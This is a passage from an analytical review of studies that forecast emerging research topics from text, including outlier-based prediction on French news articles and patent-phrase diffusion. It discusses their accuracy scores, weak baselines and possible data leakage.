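Forecasts do better in some fields than in others. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called FUSE from 2011 to 2017 to find tested ways of spotting emerging topics. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2020) uses a score from that period, the critical success index, which is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of correct flags, false alarms and misses. The detector in the worked example would score 6/(6 + 14 + 24), or 14%. According to Gracia, the study's three-year forecasts beat FUSE's target of 25% in six of nine fields. The study also predicted exceptional growth after 2018 for ten groups of papers, but Gracia could find no published score for those predictions.

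Later predictions identify more of the topics that will emerge, but give less advance notice. *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (2021) tested predictions for 1,306 new MeSH terms. The published figures suggest that about a quarter of these terms went on to emerge. Recall rose from 38% one year after a term's creation to 52% after three years, while precision barely changed, from 50% to 48%. The test used cross-validation instead of splitting the data by time, so these figures may overstate the method's accuracy.

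### Forecasts of new topics

A topic that doesn't exist yet has no growth trend to extrapolate, so the evidence for it has to come from related topics. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) presents Augur, which forecasts new computer science topics for the following two years by finding existing topics whose researchers are collaborating at a rising pace. Gracia reports precision of up to 0.86 and recall of up to 0.76 in the earlier years of its test, with lower values later.

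The most detailed recent test is *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*, in which Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia examine whether an individual article that starts as an outlier will later join a topic that hasn't formed yet. They used two sets of French news articles from 2025, 1,616 on hydrogen energy and 2,445 on climate change.

Every day, the software clustered all the articles published so far and aligned them with the previous day's clusters. An outlier article could remain an outlier, join a topic that already existed when the article appeared, or join one that formed later. Only the last kind counted as a positive case. On 9 May, for example, an article from 25 April about storing hydrogen in German salt caverns joined a new topic on underground storage.

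Because the outcome depends on the embedding, they repeated the procedure with 11 embedding models and combined the results. In the hydrogen corpus, an article counted as positive if at least four models classified it as an initial outlier and at least four classified it as anticipating a new topic. A negative article met the same outlier threshold, but no model classified it as anticipating a new topic. For climate, the minimum was six models. This left 83 positive and 254 negative articles on hydrogen, and 68 positive and 330 negative articles on climate.

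The next test used a classifier to predict the outcome from what was known on the day of publication. Its inputs were the article's position in the embedding space, features of its text such as tone and length, and early sharing on X. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Test | Hydrogen | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.912 | 0.969 |
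| Flagging every article, same test | 0.395 | 0.291 |
| Time order | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| Flagging every article, same test | 0.285 | 0.141 |

The time-ordered scores are the relevant ones for foresight, and even the lower ends of their 95% ranges (0.65 and 0.66) are well above the baseline. The score on a longer hydrogen corpus, covering just over five months, was 0.885 against a baseline of 0.432.

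Nearly all of the predictive power came from the articles' positions. In cross-validation, the classifier scored 0.900 and 0.969 using position alone, but only 0.385 and 0.226 without it. Articles far from existing topics, in sparse and uneven neighbourhoods, were the most likely to be early signs of a new topic. Analysts can use this to decide which outliers to read first.

Discarding disputed articles makes the task easier than the one an analyst faces on the day of publication, when nobody knows which articles the models will later dispute. When Zve and colleagues required only one vote, they kept nearly four times as many articles on hydrogen and nearly five times as many on climate. The classifier still did better than flagging every article, but by a much smaller margin, with cross-validated F1 scores of 0.765 against 0.611 for hydrogen and 0.778 against 0.621 for climate.

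A prediction also counts as successful if as few as five articles form a cluster in the same kind of embedding space that supplied the predictors. Some of the link between the predictors and success may be nearly automatic, since an article far from every existing topic is unlikely to join one. Zve and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to check whether the predicted topics are new or important. The climate corpus covers 62 days and the hydrogen corpus 81, which is long enough to study a news story but too short to study a technology.

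The short period also makes an article's date informative. The time-ordered test leaves out the first two weeks and a few final days. Among the articles it leaves out, 49% of those on hydrogen and 75% of those on climate were positive, compared with 17% and 8% of those it scores. Early in a corpus there are few topics to join, so a topic that an outlier later joins is likely to be new. The classifier could learn part of this pattern from the number of outliers each day, which probably grows as articles accumulate. A rule that flagged the earliest or most distant outliers would therefore be a fairer baseline than flagging everything.

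The time-ordered test may also leak future information. At each cutoff, the classifier trained on all labelled articles published by then, but an article's label depends on what happened afterwards. With a cutoff of 30 April, the salt-cavern article would be in the training data as a positive case, although its topic didn't form until 9 May. Zve and colleagues don't state whether they removed labels that nobody could have known yet. If they didn't, 0.762 and 0.800 are probably too high. They could settle the question by recomputing the labels at each cutoff, or by leaving a gap between the training and test articles, a remedy that *The New Quant* (2025) recommends for financial forecasts.

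### From texts to the world

There is much less evidence that text trends predict a technology's importance. The largest relevant study is *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, by Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024). They collected phrases new to American patents, grouped them into 1,286 technologies, and searched for them in job advertisements and in companies' earnings calls, where executives talk to investors. The 276 technologies with more than 100 mentions in earnings calls accounted for about 77% of the 51 million advertisements that named any of the technologies.

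Executives' talk about technologies is correlated with hiring, and a minority of technologies accounts for most of the correlation. But this doesn't show that the talk predicts hiring. The calls date from 2002 to 2019 and the advertisements from 2010 to 2019, so much of the talk came during or after the hiring. Kalyani and colleagues also used Wikipedia to decide which phrases named new technologies, and a technology that failed is less likely to have a page there.

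Counting mentions can understate a technology's importance, because a technology can become so ordinary that advertisements stop naming it, as has happened with electricity. If every new car could drive itself, articles might stop calling any of them "self-driving", and mentions would fall because the technology had succeeded. A backtest that ends after three years may also score an important technology as a failure, since jobs connected with a new technology take an estimated 50 years or so to spread fully across the United States.

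*Translation Readiness Index* (2026) notes that earlier studies have associated patenting with firm growth and venture capital investment, which makes patents an appealing intermediate measure between research and economic outcomes. But this association doesn't show that a growing topic in research papers leads to patents or to those economic outcomes.

Gracia tested whether early attention predicts success, using 125 drug molecules, of which 109 survived and 16 failed. A randomly chosen survivor had a stronger early signal in the literature than a randomly chosen failure 49.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. The 95% range is wide, from 35% to 65%, because so few molecules failed. Still, the result makes sense, since researchers write about a promising molecule before they know whether it works.

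*How Does Science Education Research Respond to Sociopolitical Change?* (2026) compared topic shares in Korean papers from 2008 to 2025 with conditions outside the field. No lagged correlation was significant or clearly stronger than the same-year correlation. With so few yearly values, only a very strong lead or lag would have shown up.

None of these studies fits a topic model only to documents from before a past date and then checks the topics it flags against later sales or adoption. Such a test would need perhaps fifty technologies, including ones that failed, because self-driving cars alone would give only one result. The analyst would choose the outcome beforehand, such as lidar units sold or paid robotaxi rides five years later. The signals would have to beat a forecast based on past sales alone, because a text signal that adds nothing to the sales figures is of little use to a manufacturer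 that already has them.
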